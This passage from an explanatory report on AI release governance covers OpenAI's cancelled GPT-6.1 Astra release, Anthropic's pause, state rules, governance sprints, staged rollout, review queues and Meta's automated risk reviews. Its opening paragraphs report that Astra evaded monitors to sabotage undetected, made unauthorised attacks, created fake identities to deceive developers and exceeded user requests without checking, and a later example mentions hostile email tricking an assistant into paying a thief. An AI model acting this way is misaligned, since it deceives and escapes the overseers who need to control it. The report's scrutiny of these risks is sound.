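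There was also evidence against the release. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on launch day, disclosed that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could sometimes carry out sabotage undetected. Later that month, the UK AI Security Institute reported that in simulations Astra made unauthorised attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. For example, it created fake identities to deceive software developers. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) notes that the model often seemed to know it was in a simulation, but that one of the institute's researchers still found the behaviour concerning.

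The gate clearly affected this release. But OpenAI seems to have worked out the standard for a Critical model while it had one waiting to launch. Setting risk levels in advance is meant to prevent this.

On September 28, OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the next version of its model. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". According to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, it showed high levels of deception and went beyond what users had asked without checking with them. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, calls the decision a delay, while others describe the model as scrapped. Both descriptions are partly accurate, since OpenAI cancelled this release but planned to build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model.

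A capability threshold alone would not have stopped this release, because the previous Astra had already reached the highest level. The new model failed because of its behaviour. The decision was also commercially difficult to announce the day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, and Jackson reports that some users promised to switch to Anthropic.

On November 30, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models, delaying some launches. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that the aim was to make sure safety measures keep up with development. The problem was the company's misuse classifiers, which screen for attempts to use a model for harm. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as saying they were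 not yet good enough for more capable models. The six weeks in Johnson's headline appear to refer to a separate delay in training the next model.

This decision comes closest to a proper release criterion because it ties the pause to a particular safeguard that testers can measure. Anthropic's policy did not require the pause, so the company was still willing to stop after dropping its unilateral commitment in February. Without that commitment, however, it was free to start again whenever it chose.

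The pause may also have cost Anthropic less than lost sales alone would suggest. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. One morning's trading is weak evidence, and Amodei had announced several other things in the same essay. But some investors and customers may value caution, which a count of lost sales leaves out.

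### Should companies hold the gate?

Jackson thinks withholding GPT-6.1 Astra was the right decision but that OpenAI should not have been the one to make it. Developers gain from having the best model on the market, and competitors may take advantage of any delay. The delay calculation supports this argument because a company has little reason to count harm to outsiders, whereas protecting them is part of a government's job.

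China's government has gone furthest in deciding on release itself. Under rules in force since August 2023, a generative AI service that could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register with the authorities before it opens to the public. Under a 2024 technical standard, testers check the answers to at least 1,000 prompts by hand, and at least 90% must be acceptable. The service must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of prompts it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample it should answer.

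A state can evidently apply numerical release criteria to many products, as China does. But whoever runs a release test also decides what counts as harm, and China's test focuses mostly on what a service says, including whether it says anything politically forbidden, and much less on whether a model could help with a cyberattack.

Developers don't need the European Commission's approval to release a general-purpose AI model in the EU, but those that sign the EU's code of practice must give its AI Office a *model report* by the time the model goes on the market, with a short extension in some cases. In the report, the developer explains why it considers the model's risks acceptable. OpenAI says its justification includes the foreseeable conditions under which it would no longer hold. A regulator could watch for those conditions after launch. The Commission can restrict or recall a dangerous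 model.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and to publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, including violations of the developer's own framework.

This gives some company promises legal force, but it matters which document contains them. OpenAI complies with the law through its Frontier Governance Framework, not its Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) calls the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The legal document does include a real gate, since OpenAI commits not to deploy a model with residual risk above acceptable levels without further safeguards. Anthropic also keeps its legal commitments separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. The fine is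 also small. In the earlier example, a three-week delay cost $4.5 million, so a company that cared only about money would pay a single fine rather than wait.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027. The version the legislature passed would have banned releasing any frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban and brought the law closer to California's.

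In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that federal law should let the US government block the public release, training or internal use of a frontier model that poses an unacceptable risk to the public. Amodei wants a well-defined administrative process for these decisions, so that officials can't make them arbitrarily or in secret. States could still pass stricter laws in most areas.

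David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The term describes an industry shaping regulation to suit itself, often at the expense of smaller competitors. The worry is reasonable, because a company with billions in revenue can afford a compliance department and a start-up may not be able to. Former employees of the big developers may also write the tests.

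However, the power over releases would apply to Anthropic's own models, and Anthropic's policy recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary work. The charge of regulatory capture is most useful for settling details, such as who sits on the deciding body and how large a developer must be before the rules apply. A government could also use the power to punish a company it disliked, which is a good reason to require it to explain its decisions publicly and allow appeals.

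A harder objection is that nobody can yet make these judgments reliably. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, expects disputed decisions to be unavoidable given the state of the science. Lifland still supports the power to block releases, because the alternative is trusting companies to weigh risks to the public against benefits to themselves.

Lifland favours a cap on the computing power that companies can use for AI research, which officials could enforce without deciding whether each model is safe. According to Johnson, Amodei is open to limits on computing power but prefers to block models that lack matching safeguards, because this rewards developers for making models safer. A cap would slow careful developers as much as careless ones, but it would be easier to enforce consistently, whereas blocking models works only as well as the tests used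 to judge them.

The evidence on GPT-6 Astra shows how hard such a decision could be. OpenAI found the model better behaved than its predecessor, while the UK institute found that it attacked more often. They used different tests, so both results could be correct. If a regulator had received both before launch, its decision might have depended on who had the burden of proof. A rule requiring OpenAI to show that Astra was safe would probably have blocked its release. Amodei's wording, under which the government may block a model that presents an unacceptable risk, seems to require the government to prove the danger, and Astra might well have passed.

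## Running governance sprints alongside deployment sprints

If assessment starts only when building ends, the release has to wait for the whole assessment. *SafeScrum*, a web page from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, reports that in some safety-critical software projects the manufacturer finished the safety case up to six months after writing the last code. A *governance sprint* is meant to prevent that wait. It is a short fixed period, matched to a deployment sprint, in which assessors do the assessment, policy and oversight work for the changes developers are building at the same time.

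The term "governance sprint" comes from practitioners and has no settled meaning. Credo AI's *AI Governance Sprint*, for instance, is a two-week programme of training and advice for organisations that are setting up or improving their AI governance. Most of the evidence on assessing a system while building it comes from similar methods with other names.

### Eight weeks to a payment feature

Suppose the company's own software team is connecting the office assistant to the bank in four two-week deployment sprints. A governance sprint runs alongside each one.

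| Week | Step | Product team hands over | Assessors hand over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Classify the change | One page on what the assistant will be able to access and do | The depth of review it needs |
| 2 | Draft the assessment from the design | The payment design and a list of permissions | A draft impact assessment and a list of safeguards to build |
| 3 | Agree the tests and pass marks | A simulated bank to test against | The tests and pass marks, fixed in writing |
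| 4 | Build oversight tools | A working stop switch and the €500 bank limit | Faults found in a first practice drill |
| 5 | Build oversight tools | The payment reviewers' screen and the activity log | Comments from the accounts staff who will use them |
| 6 | Test a near-final version | A version that will change only to fix faults | All test results, including failures |
| 7 | Recheck what changed | A list of every change since week 6 | New results for everything those changes affect |
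| 8 | Decide | The final configuration and the rollout plan | Finished assessments and a recommendation to the finance director |

The assessors need only a design for their first three weeks of work. If they waited until the team finished building in week 5, the decision would move from week 8 to week 11, or later if they then asked for an unplanned stop switch.

The company has to write down the pass marks, like the acceptable level of risk, before anyone sees the results. It can derive some of them from the risk it has agreed to tolerate. With 300 payments a day, one error in 1,000 and a €500 limit, the expected loss is at most €150 a day if reviewers catch nothing. The company tolerates €100 a day, so reviewers must catch at least a third of the wrong payments. In a test with 30 forged invoices, a third is 10, but the pass mark should be higher because reviewers can more easily pass a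 small test by luck. Reviewers who can really catch only a third would score 15 or more about 4% of the time, so 15 is a reasonable mark.

In weeks 4 and 5, the stop switch and the reviewers' screen are on the same task list as the payment feature, with developers and time assigned to them. If a separate compliance department requested them instead, they would have to compete with the tasks on that list for developers' time. Accounts staff can also try the tools while there is still time to change them.

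Suppose reviewers catch only 11 of the 30 forgeries in week 6. The team redesigns the screen to highlight recent changes to a supplier's bank details, and in week 7 the reviewers catch 18 of 30 new forgeries. The assessors should allow a retest only after a real change like this one, because a second attempt at the same test raises the chance of a lucky pass from about 4% to more than 8%.

The feature can launch in week 8 at the earliest. If it fails again in week 7, the launch moves to a later sprint, and the company can still ship other finished work that doesn't depend on payments.

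The final tests can't move earlier, because a result from week 4 describes a system that will have changed by week 8. SafeScrum, a method for building safety-critical software in sprints, includes a safety check in every sprint but still keeps a final validation after the last one. Its developers expect the earlier checks to make that validation shorter. Even if frontier developers plan early, as Campos and colleagues propose, they still have to measure the model itself.

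### Which late changes reopen the assessment

If the assistant gets a new model, a redesigned reviewers' screen or a higher payment limit in week 7, the expiry rules in its safety case show which tests to repeat. But if it gets permission to add new suppliers, the team should go back to week 1, because the assistant could then pay a stranger.

Stålhane, Katta and Myklebust write that in safety engineering, any change that affects the safety requirements after the safety analysis is finished needs a *change impact analysis*, a check of what else the change could affect. Teams usually complete this analysis before they start developing the change, which can delay the work and miss problems that appear only during building.

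*Agile Change Impact Analysis of Safety Critical Software* (Stålhane, Hanssen and colleagues) proposes doing a short impact analysis before development, after which the team does the rest in each sprint's planning and review meetings. For a simple change, the developer does a brief analysis and records why the change counts as simple. Other changes need a code review for effects on safety and a written decision. Pilots in Norwegian industry were only starting when the paper came out.

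The weak point is the developer's judgment of what is simple. Stålhane and colleagues cite research finding that many software engineers judge the effects of a change by intuition and miss some of them. The sample checks for misclassified changes would help here too, especially in the last two weeks.

### Making assessment part of ordinary work

Many software teams keep a *definition of done*, a checklist that work must satisfy before the team counts it as finished. For the payment feature, the checklist could require every new permission to appear in the impact assessment and every new action to appear in the activity log. The team then updates the assessment as it builds the software, so nobody has to reconstruct two months of decisions in week 8.

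*Operationalizing the EU AI Act in Agile Software Development* (Schrader, Schön and colleagues, 2026) turns duties under the AI Act into 12 items that teams can add to their checklists and regular meetings. Eleven practitioners rated the items out of five. Regular human review of AI outputs had a median score of 5 for both relevance and feasibility. Documenting how AI had influenced each piece of work scored only 3 for feasibility, and the strongest objection was the effort for teams with no established way to record it. Practitioners also reported that teams under pressure to deliver dropped separate compliance meetings first.

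That last finding is a good argument for using existing meetings. But the sample was small, came largely from the researchers' professional networks and included no compliance specialists or data scientists. The participants were also judging a proposal, so their answers don't show whether teams would follow it for a year. And a team that owns its checklist can shorten it, which is one reason to keep a separate release decision.

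Reusing evidence that hasn't expired saves more time. For example, the company has already tested how the drafting assistant responds to hostile email. But Salameh and Jaradat's *A Safety-Centric Change Management Framework by Tailoring Agile and V-Model Processes* notes that a change can refute a safety claim as well as cast doubt on the evidence for it. When the assistant could only write drafts, an email that fooled it led to a strange draft, which an employee could delete. Once the assistant can pay invoices, the same email could trick it into paying a thief. So even if the old test results are still accurate, the old pass mark could be far too lenient.

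Software can do some of the repetitive checking. Every night, the deployment system could run the assistant on test invoices, attempt a payment above the limit, and compare the assistant's current permissions with those listed in the impact assessment. *Streamlining change approval*, from the DORA research programme on software delivery, also recommends continuously analysing changes to flag high-risk ones early, so that people can examine them more closely.

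*Compliance Cards* (2024) proposes an algorithm that uses standardised descriptions of an AI project, its models and its datasets to predict whether the project complies with the AI Act. Such a tool could quickly spot a missing document or an unapproved dataset. But it relies on what people enter, so if the team writes that staff can stop payments within five minutes, somebody still has to run a drill to check.

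### Staged rollout

In a *staged rollout*, developers release a change to a small share of users first and widen the release only if monitoring shows no problem. DORA describes how developers can install new code without activating it, switch it on for one user, and then gradually switch it on for everyone. *Rollback* means returning to the last version that worked.

The Australian Government's technical standard for AI makes part of this compulsory for agencies. Statement 35 requires them to release AI systems in phases and to check the whole system, including its model and data, before release. The standard also calls for them to understand what automatic model updates would do and whether they can turn the updates off. Statement 36 recommends automatic rollback after critical failures that the agency has defined in advance, and leaves other failures to human judgment.

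For the office assistant, the company could start with 5% of payments, or 15 a day, for ten working days. It would write down the thresholds before the first payment:

- If the assistant attempts a payment above €500 or to a supplier not on file, the software switches payments off.
- If anyone finds a wrong payment, the company pauses the rollout until it knows the cause.
- If nobody is on watch, payments wait.

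At 2.4 minutes each, one employee could check all 15 daily payments in 36 minutes. If the true error rate is one in 100, ten times what the company assumed, and the employee notices every error, there is a 78% chance that at least one will appear among the first 150 payments (1 − 0.99¹⁵⁰). If the rate is one in 1,000, as the company assumed, there is still a 14% chance that an error will pause the rollout, which is tolerable.

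That still leaves a 22% chance that a system much worse than expected gets through the first stage. A second stage with 25% of payments, or 750 over ten working days, would almost certainly reveal the problem. But the company would learn about it from mistakes that affect real suppliers, so staged rollout can't replace the 3,000 test invoices. The company should also leave out of the first stage any supplier that couldn't pay its staff if one invoice went unpaid.

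Rollback restores the software but does not undo the consequences of the release, so the company needs more evidence before the first stage of deployment when a potential harm is harder to reverse.

### What trials have found

ECCOLA is a deck of 21 cards for raising ethical questions during software development. Each card explains why an issue matters, lists questions about it for the team, gives an example and leaves space for notes. For each sprint, the team picks the cards that seem relevant. *ECCOLA* (Vakkuri, Kemell and Abrahamsson, 2020) describes how the deck was developed.

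The researchers first tried an existing business ethics method on student teams. It prompted discussion, but the teams quickly lost commitment once it was no longer compulsory. The researchers then tested three versions of ECCOLA, a card-based method, with 27 student teams designing ideas for autonomous shipping. The students' notes showed that they had analysed ethical problems and changed their ideas as a result. But the students found the process too heavy and picked out individual cards despite instructions to follow every step, so the researchers made selecting cards the official method.

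Two developers later used a version of the cards on a real blockchain project alongside Scrum, a common way of organising work in sprints. They used about six cards per sprint and liked the combination. *Implementation of Ethically Aligned Design with Ethical User stories* (2021) describes a port-terminal project in which the cards helped produce ethical requirements in the same short format as a team's other tasks.

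These trials suggest that developers will consider ethics during a sprint if the method is light enough. They don't show that the resulting products harm fewer people. Vakkuri and colleagues acknowledge that no benchmark exists for what counts as sufficiently ethical, which makes a measured effect hard to prove. A year later, *Governance of Ethical and Trustworthy AI Systems* (2021) noted that ECCOLA had not been analyzed beyond its own development and validation. If teams choose their own cards, they can skip the awkward ones, so a gate would need to make a few compulsory.

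SafeScrum is stricter, because its users need a certificate under IEC 61508, an international safety standard for electronic systems. Teams list safety requirements separately from ordinary features, or at least label them, and record which features affect which requirements. *Agile practices when developing safety systems* (Myklebust, Lyngby and Stålhane, 2018) adds a daily-meeting question about whether the completed work affects safety. A second team works alongside the developers on safety tasks, and independent testers run some of the tests during the sprint.

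SINTEF reports that certification bodies said in 2015 they would accept the approach. This is meaningful evidence that sprints can satisfy a demanding outside assessor, though SINTEF developed the approach and has an interest in its success. In response to the delays of up to six months, SINTEF later included the safety case from the first day of the project.

*An Exploratory Study on Applying a Scrum Development Process for Safety-Critical Systems* (Wang, Ramadani and Wagner, 2017) tested an extension of SafeScrum with 14 students over a year. The students built a smart home with an automated parking system, a smoke alarm and a coffee machine. They used ordinary Scrum for five three-week sprints, then added a safety analysis to each subsequent sprint. In the first sprint with the analysis, the team identified 6 software hazards and dealt with 3 of them. In the second, it identified 10 and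 dealt with 6.

The students rated the new process as slightly less agile than ordinary Scrum, and much worse on the timing of planning. Safety requirements arrived too late to shape the design, some had no clear test for completion, and the safety expert was rarely present. The researchers then added a planning meeting a week before each sprint, a weekly safety meeting and a safety expert within the team. Most agility ratings stayed good, and the researchers judged that safety work had improved overall.

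The trial supports writing pass marks early, as in week 3 of the assistant's schedule. It is weaker evidence about safety, because the researchers counted hazards and requirements, and those numbers depend on which features the team is building. There was also no comparison team, and the students were gaining experience during the trial. Van der Veen tried a simplified SafeScrum in a very small firm, with results described as promising, but only for two sprints on a low-risk project.

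At QUMAS, a larger company in Ireland that makes compliance software for the life sciences industry, quality staff audited each three-week sprint within three days of its end. Outside audits that used to take two days took less than one, because auditors could trace each requirement through to the finished code. The University of Limerick's *Scaling Agile Methods* calls this approach R-Scrum. QUMAS is only one company and already had a strong quality system, so a firm without such a system shouldn't expect the same saving.

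None of these trials tested a release gate for a modern AI system. Campos and colleagues propose doing the work before the final training run, but there is little experience with that either. Ziosi and colleagues found in 2026 that developers still made only limited use of established risk management for frontier AI.

### Survey findings on outside approval

DORA's findings are the main evidence against a gate run by people outside the team. Many IT departments send changes to a *change advisory board*, a committee that approves them before they go live. DORA's 2019 survey research found that approval by this kind of board, or by a senior manager outside the team, was associated with slower delivery. It found no evidence that more formal outside review was associated with a lower *change fail rate*, the share of changes that cause a fault in live service.

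According to DORA, slow approval encourages teams to release changes in large batches. When a large batch fails, it does more damage, and the cause is harder to find. Approval board members may also be too far from the work to understand a change. DORA recommends peer review and automated tests for ordinary changes, with extra scrutiny for risky ones.

An earlier analysis found much the same. The 2018 book *Accelerate*, quoted in Octopus Deploy's *Change Advisory Boards Don't Work*, used survey data from 2014 to 2017 and found no correlation between outside approval and the change fail rate. The Octopus Deploy article also mentions that some organisations introduce boards after a series of failed releases. A board could therefore be preventing failures in an organisation that had more of them to begin with, and a survey can't distinguish that from a board that achieves nothing.

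The outcome DORA measures is also too narrow for an impact assessment. A hiring tool that rejects disabled applicants would count as a successful change if it never crashed. DORA's results therefore show little about whether outside reviewers prevent discrimination, privacy violations or misuse. They also don't show what happens when a board reviews only the few most dangerous changes, as it would under a tiered gate.

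Forrester's *The New Change Management* supports that distinction. Its survey research found no correlation between sending every change to a board and better results, but a strong correlation between effective change management and keeping systems available. The second correlation may arise simply because organisations with reliable systems rate their own processes more highly.

Boards also seem to refuse very little. High Scalability's *The Swedbank Outage shows that Change Controls don't work* (2023) summarises the UK financial regulator's review of about one million changes. Boards approved more than 90% of major changes, and some firms rejected none in 2019. As with impact assessments, a low refusal rate doesn't prove that a review is weak, but a board that never refuses a change is hard to justify if it also causes delay.

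Taken together, the surveys are a strong argument for tiering and against sending every change to a committee.

### Separating help from approval

Assessors who work inside a product team learn things that a distant committee would miss. A governance specialist writing in IAPP's *AI governance data governance gone wild* spent years sending out policies that people did not follow. The turning point came when the specialist began attending sprint reviews and other meetings where people made the decisions. *Challenges of Scaled Agile for Safety-Critical Systems* (2019) finds that SafeScrum and R-Scrum both involve assessors or auditors during development.

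But after seven weeks of helping colleagues meet a launch date, an assessor may want the launch almost as much as they do. The assessor may also be slow to notice that the reviewers' screen doesn't work, having suggested it. Myklebust and colleagues warn that people in independent roles shouldn't work too closely with the other teams. Campos and colleagues recommend internal auditors who report to a committee of the board, partly to free them from peer pressure within the teams that handle the risk.

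The usual remedy is to have some people help the team and others approve its work. In R-Scrum, quality assurance is a separate role because regulations require it to be independent of the developers. At QUMAS, quality staff attended the team's review meetings and then audited the sprint. Wang and colleagues also had safety experts inside and outside the team, but their outside expert was the product owner, who decides what the team should build. Their trial therefore tested whether two experts improve communication, but it did not test independence.

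For the payment feature, an assessor inside the team could draft the impact assessment and help design the stop switch. A second reviewer, who reports to someone with no stake in the launch, would approve the pass marks in week 3, plant the forged invoices in week 6 and make the recommendation in week 8. The finance director would still sign. Any unresolved objection from the first assessor should go to the second reviewer without passing through the product manager.

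This arrangement is difficult when reviewers are scarce because it needs two qualified people. A small company could swap assessors between two product teams, so that each helps one team and checks the other. They might still go easy on each other, but neither would approve their own work.

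## When releases arrive faster than reviews

If product teams finish changes faster than reviewers can assess them, the changes wait, and pressure builds to approve them with less scrutiny. Swapping reviewers between teams doesn't increase their number. Governance sprints shorten the wait after the code is finished, but reviewers still have the same amount of work.

### The gate as a queue

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives a rough way to predict the delay. The *arrival rate* is the average number of changes that reach the reviewers each month. *Review capacity* is the average number they could finish in a month if they never ran out of work. In the simplest model:

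*average time in review, in months = 1 ÷ (review capacity − arrival rate)*

This time includes the wait and the review. Suppose the reviewers at the company with the office assistant cover all the company's AI features and can complete 10 full reviews a month.

| Changes arriving each month | Average time in review | Average number in review at once |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Half a month | 4 |
| 9 | One month | 9 |
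| 9.5 | Two months | 19 |
| 12 | No stable average | Grows by about two a month |

Raising arrivals from 8 to 9.5 a month, an increase of less than 20%, quadruples the time in review. Work arrives unevenly, so reviewers sometimes run out of changes to review, and they can't save that spare time for a busy week. With 8 arrivals, they are free 20% of the time on average and can clear a backlog fairly quickly, but with 9.5 they are free only 5% of the time, so each backlog lasts much longer.

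The formula no longer applies when 12 changes arrive each month. Reviewers finish only 10, so the backlog grows by two a month and reaches about 24 after a year. Clearing it would take 2.4 months even if no more changes arrived.

The formula assumes that changes arrive at random around a steady average, that most reviews are short but a few are very long, and that the reviewers work as one team on one change at a time, in order of arrival. It also assumes that nobody withdraws or holds back a change because the queue is long. Real gates don't always fit these assumptions. Waits will be longer if several teams submit their work on the last day of the same sprint. If every review took the same time, the average wait at 9.5 arrivals would be about one month instead of two.

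These are also long-run averages. At 9.5 arrivals a month, a queue that starts empty takes years to build up fully, so a new gate may look better in its first few months than it will later. In this model, about one change in 20 takes more than three times the average, which is about six weeks when the average is half a month.

The model is therefore better as a warning than as a forecast. A company that plans to keep its reviewers fully busy should expect long delays.

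### Sending most changes down a lighter path

Tiering can reduce the number of changes that need full review to a level reviewers can handle. If 70% of the 12 monthly arrivals need only automated tests, 3.6 changes a month still go to full review. The average time in review falls to 1 ÷ (10 − 3.6), or 0.16 months (about five days).

The risk depends on how many changes are assigned to the wrong path. If 5% of the 8.4 changes a month on the light path needed a full review, about five a year would go live without one, possibly including the change that lets the assistant add new suppliers.

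This company could be more cautious without adding much delay. If it sent only 60% of changes down the light path, reviewers would get 4.8 changes a month and the average time would rise from about five days to about six. The extra day is worthwhile if the additional reviews go to the changes whose classification was most doubtful.

The same shift would cause much longer delays for an overstretched team. If its reviewers could complete only five full reviews a month, the average wait would rise from three weeks to five months. They would then have a strong reason to accept a "low-risk" label without looking closely.

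### How AI tools add to the queue

AI coding tools are increasing the number of changes that developers submit. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized business software company asked its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by accepted *pull requests* (proposed code changes) per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examined 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at the company between January 2024 and April 2026.

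The developers started using AI tools at different times. The researchers measured how much each developer's monthly output changed after they started, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. This removes the effect of events that affected everyone equally, such as a holiday. The method can't fully rule out that keen developers changed other habits in the month they took up AI.

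Proposed changes per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. He et al. attribute an increase of about 1.5 times to each developer's own use of AI. The rest of the increase occurred across all developers at once, and the data can't show how much of it AI caused.

Total volume matters more to reviewers than output per developer. Volume grew by a factor of 3.1, while the number of people reviewing code grew by a factor of only 1.5. If a release gate that received 8 changes a month and had capacity for 10 grew in the same proportions, it would receive about 25 and have capacity for 15, so its backlog would grow by about 10 changes a month.

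The company kept pace mainly by moving review to software. The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. Human reviewers also commented less often, on about 21% of changes, down from about 39%.

Even so, developers did not later revert, or undo, a larger share of changes. That is meaningful evidence against a sudden drop in quality, and a reason not to assume that every lost human review lets a fault through. But He and colleagues warn that reverts are a coarse measure that can miss defects, incidents and hard-to-maintain code.

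Other companies may see a smaller increase, because this one was enthusiastic about AI and did not limit spending on the tools. Most code changes add no new capability, so the number reaching a release gate may grow more slowly than the number of pull requests.

AI developers show signs of the same shift. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analyses public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of changes that showed no sign of AI use, and that rate held steady throughout the period. The rate for changes with signs of AI use was typically about eight percentage points lower, but this gap disappears after adjusting for differences between contributors.

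The rate was lowest, below 30%, among contributors the analysis calls "fleet operators". Their work already received less review than other contributors' work in early 2024, before AI agents were in use, when the rate was about 50%. AI can therefore explain only part of the difference between the two groups.

The volume of work may be growing even faster inside the leading companies. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI gets over three days' worth of research from its AI agents for each day of work by its human researchers. If even a small share of that work needs human review, a fixed number of reviewers will struggle to keep up.

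### More reviewers or fewer launches

Hiring reviewers addresses the shortage directly, but a company needs more capacity than the average number of arrivals. With 12 arrivals a month, it needs capacity for 14 reviews a month to bring the time in review back to half a month. Reviewers would then be free about 14% of the time, which a manager looking for savings might see as waste. They could use that time for work that can wait, such as spot checks of changes on the light path. New reviewers also need training, usually from existing ones, so capacity may fall before it rises.

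Another option is to limit how many changes enter review. Suppose the company accepts eight a month while product teams still propose 12. Reviews would again take about half a month, but managers would have to drop, combine or postpone four changes every month, so some features would be delayed before their review began.

The main benefit of limiting simultaneous launches is that product managers, who know which features matter most to customers, have to choose what to postpone. Without a limit, reviewers face 12 teams that each want an answer, and may rush every review. Fewer launches at once also make it easier to trace a fault to the change that caused it. A fixed waiting period between major releases would similarly spread out the work.

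Teams can easily evade a limit on the number of submissions by bundling changes. Three changes submitted together count as one submission but take longer to review than one change, so reviewers can handle fewer submissions. The company could instead limit the estimated hours of review work, with the reviewers making the estimates.

### Shorter reviews

If reviewers halved the time they spent on each change, their capacity would double to 20 a month. With twelve changes arriving each month, each would then clear review in less than four days on average. This could make releases more dangerous, depending on what the reviewers left out.

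In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. *Need Longer AI Testing Time* (Goldbach, 2025) reproduces the article, in which Cristina Criddle drew on eight people familiar with the company's tests. Testers had six months with GPT-4 before its 2023 launch, but some had less than a week with o3. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that testers found some of its dangerous capabilities only two months into testing.

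The article also described gaps in the testing. OpenAI had committed to training special versions of its models to see how far someone could push them towards misuse, such as making a virus spread more easily. It had done this only to a limited extent, with an older and less capable model. It also tested near-final versions of models, then kept improving them before release.

OpenAI replied that automated tests and other efficiencies had shortened the process, and that it tested its models thoroughly, especially for catastrophic risks. It said the versions it had tested were "basically identical" to those it launched. Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had "a good balance" between speed and thoroughness.

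Both accounts could be accurate. Software can run a known set of tests in hours, so a shorter schedule doesn't necessarily mean fewer tests. Automated testing helps less with dangers that nobody has listed, because people need time to explore the model and follow up on odd results. Testers who learned from GPT-4 might find similar problems sooner in o3, but that experience would help less with new kinds of problems. Neither the article nor OpenAI's reply gives any measure of what the shorter tests missed.

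The complaint persisted in July 2026, when Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported that some testers were getting far less time with models before release. Computing costs were also rising, and the models' abilities were becoming harder to measure. Apollo Research's access to Astra was similarly short, and its three days of testing could not support a firm conclusion.

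A company can shorten reviews more safely if it reuses evidence that hasn't expired, automates repeatable tests, and keeps a minimum period for open-ended exploration. If a launch date cuts into that period, the company should treat the cut as a waiver.

### Automated reviews at Meta

Software can also take over part of the review. *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy* (Allyn and Bond, NPR, May 2025) reported that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its product risk reviews. Until then, human assessors had to approve an update to Facebook, Instagram or WhatsApp before it went to billions of users.

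According to internal documents that NPR obtained, a product team would now fill in a questionnaire and, in most cases, receive an "instant decision" from an AI system. The decision would list the risks and what the team had to do about them. Before launch, the team would confirm for itself that it had met those requirements. People would still review some projects, such as those with new kinds of risk, but the product team would decide whether to request a human review.

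Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions, that people still handled "novel and complex issues", and that it audited the automated decisions. But the documents showed that Meta was considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people.

Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, disputed NPR's description in a discussion with IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta," he said. People write rules in advance, for example on when a product must delete data, and software applies them. If the software flags a problem, or the rules don't cover an issue, a person assesses it. Sherman confirmed that teams would use the questionnaire and get an instant decision.

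The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because people can control the rules even if nobody reviews a particular feature before it launches. This may work well when a rule covers the risk and the team describes its product accurately. It works badly when the team doesn't recognise a risk, because the completed questionnaire may then contain nothing for the software to flag.

Former employees disagreed about how far to take this. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told NPR that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and are not judged mainly on privacy. Krieger said some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks". Katie Harbath, who worked on public policy at Facebook for a decade, thought a company that wanted both speed and quality would have to use more AI, with people checking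 it.

Meta then reduced its review staff, cutting more than 100 jobs in its privacy and risk teams in October 2025, according to Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams*. Michel Protti, Meta's chief compliance and privacy officer for product, explained that technology could now handle routine processes (Shibu, 2025, *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs*).

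By March 2026, AI was doing the first pass in most cases. In *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review*, Protti (2026) writes that Meta conducts tens of thousands of reviews a year and that experts check the AI's work for accuracy. Manual processes, Protti writes, should be "the fallback — not the default". Protti reports that the system finds risks earlier and applies safeguards more consistently, but gives no figures for the risks it misses.

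At this scale, even a small error rate leads to many mistakes. Suppose a company does 20,000 reviews a year and automates 18,000 of them. If auditors check 300 of the automated reviews at random and find no mistakes, the true error rate could still be almost 1%, or nearly 180 mistaken approvals a year. To show that the rate is much lower, the company would need to audit thousands of decisions. It could instead concentrate its audits on the features that could do the most harm.

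The benefit of automation also depends on what a company does with the time it saves. In the earlier example, the light path left 3.6 full reviews a month for a team that could do 10. If the company then cut the team's capacity to four a month, the average time in review would rise from five days to two and a half months. The remaining reviewers would handle only the hardest cases, which probably take longer, so the real delay could be worse. Meta may have kept enough experts to avoid this, but it has published too little for outsiders to tell.

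### Deadlines for reviewers

A company could instead give its reviewers a deadline. Product teams like the certainty, and a deadline can stop a difficult case from sitting untouched for months. But it doesn't add capacity, so if changes keep arriving faster than reviewers can assess them, the reviewers can meet the deadline only by doing less work on each one.

US drug approval provides some evidence on what happens next. The FDA had no deadlines for reviewing new drugs in the two decades before 1992. A law passed that year let it collect fees from drug companies, which helped pay for more reviewers, and in return it accepted deadlines. By 2008 it was promising to decide 90% of applications within 10 months.

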